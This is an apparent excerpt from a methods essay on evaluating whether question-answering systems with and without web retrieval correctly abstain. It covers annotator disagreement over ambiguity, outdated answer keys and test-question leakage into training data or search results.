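People agree fairly well on whether a system abstained. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 91.5% of 200 replies. It is harder to judge whether the system should have abstained, because that depends on whether the question was ambiguous. Applying the stricter definition in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* reversed many of the labels in AmbigNQ. The correction for judge errors doesn't help here, because Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their differences by a fixed rule.

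Questions that annotators disagree about can decide the result. Suppose some annotators consider a few of the 100 unsettled questions clear, and by their reading ten of the definite answers given with retrieval and three of those given without it were right. Both systems would then have 57 unsupported answers, with no difference between them. Researchers could keep every annotator's label, report the unanimous questions separately, and score the disputed ones both ways. If the conclusion changes with the scoring, it depends on how ambiguity is defined, and readers need to know which definition supports it.

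### Stale answers and leaked questions

Answer keys go out of date, which can bias the comparison against systems that retrieve current information. Xie and colleagues illustrate an answerable question with "Where was the last world cup held?" and give the answer as Qatar. The 2026 tournament has since taken place in Canada, Mexico and the United States. Under the old key, a system that searches the web and answers correctly would fail, while an unaided model with old training data would pass. Testers can prevent this by writing a date into the question or by checking the key again on the day of the test.

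Time can also change which questions call for abstention. AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers have changed since a model's training, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). An unaided model is right to abstain on these or to give the date of its information, but a model with web search can look up the current answer, so each arm of the test needs its own label for the correct response.

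Test questions can leak into training data, which mainly inflates the unaided model's score and can make retrieval look less useful. Setiawan used two public datasets and could not rule this out. Writing new questions and keeping part of the test private both reduce the risk. The record of prior knowledge can also help reveal leaks, because a model that answers a very obscure question correctly without retrieval may have seen it before.

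Leaks through search affect only the own-search arm. A published test may be online with its answer key, a risk that Pham and colleagues ran into with GPT-5. If a question is unsettled, even a page that lists it as unanswerable gives away the right behaviour. The researchers should block pages that contain or discuss the test, and check the saved search results for exact matches with the questions. Paraphrased leaks are harder to catch, so if the own-search arm does much better on published questions than on new ones of the same kind, the researchers should recheck its results on the published questions.
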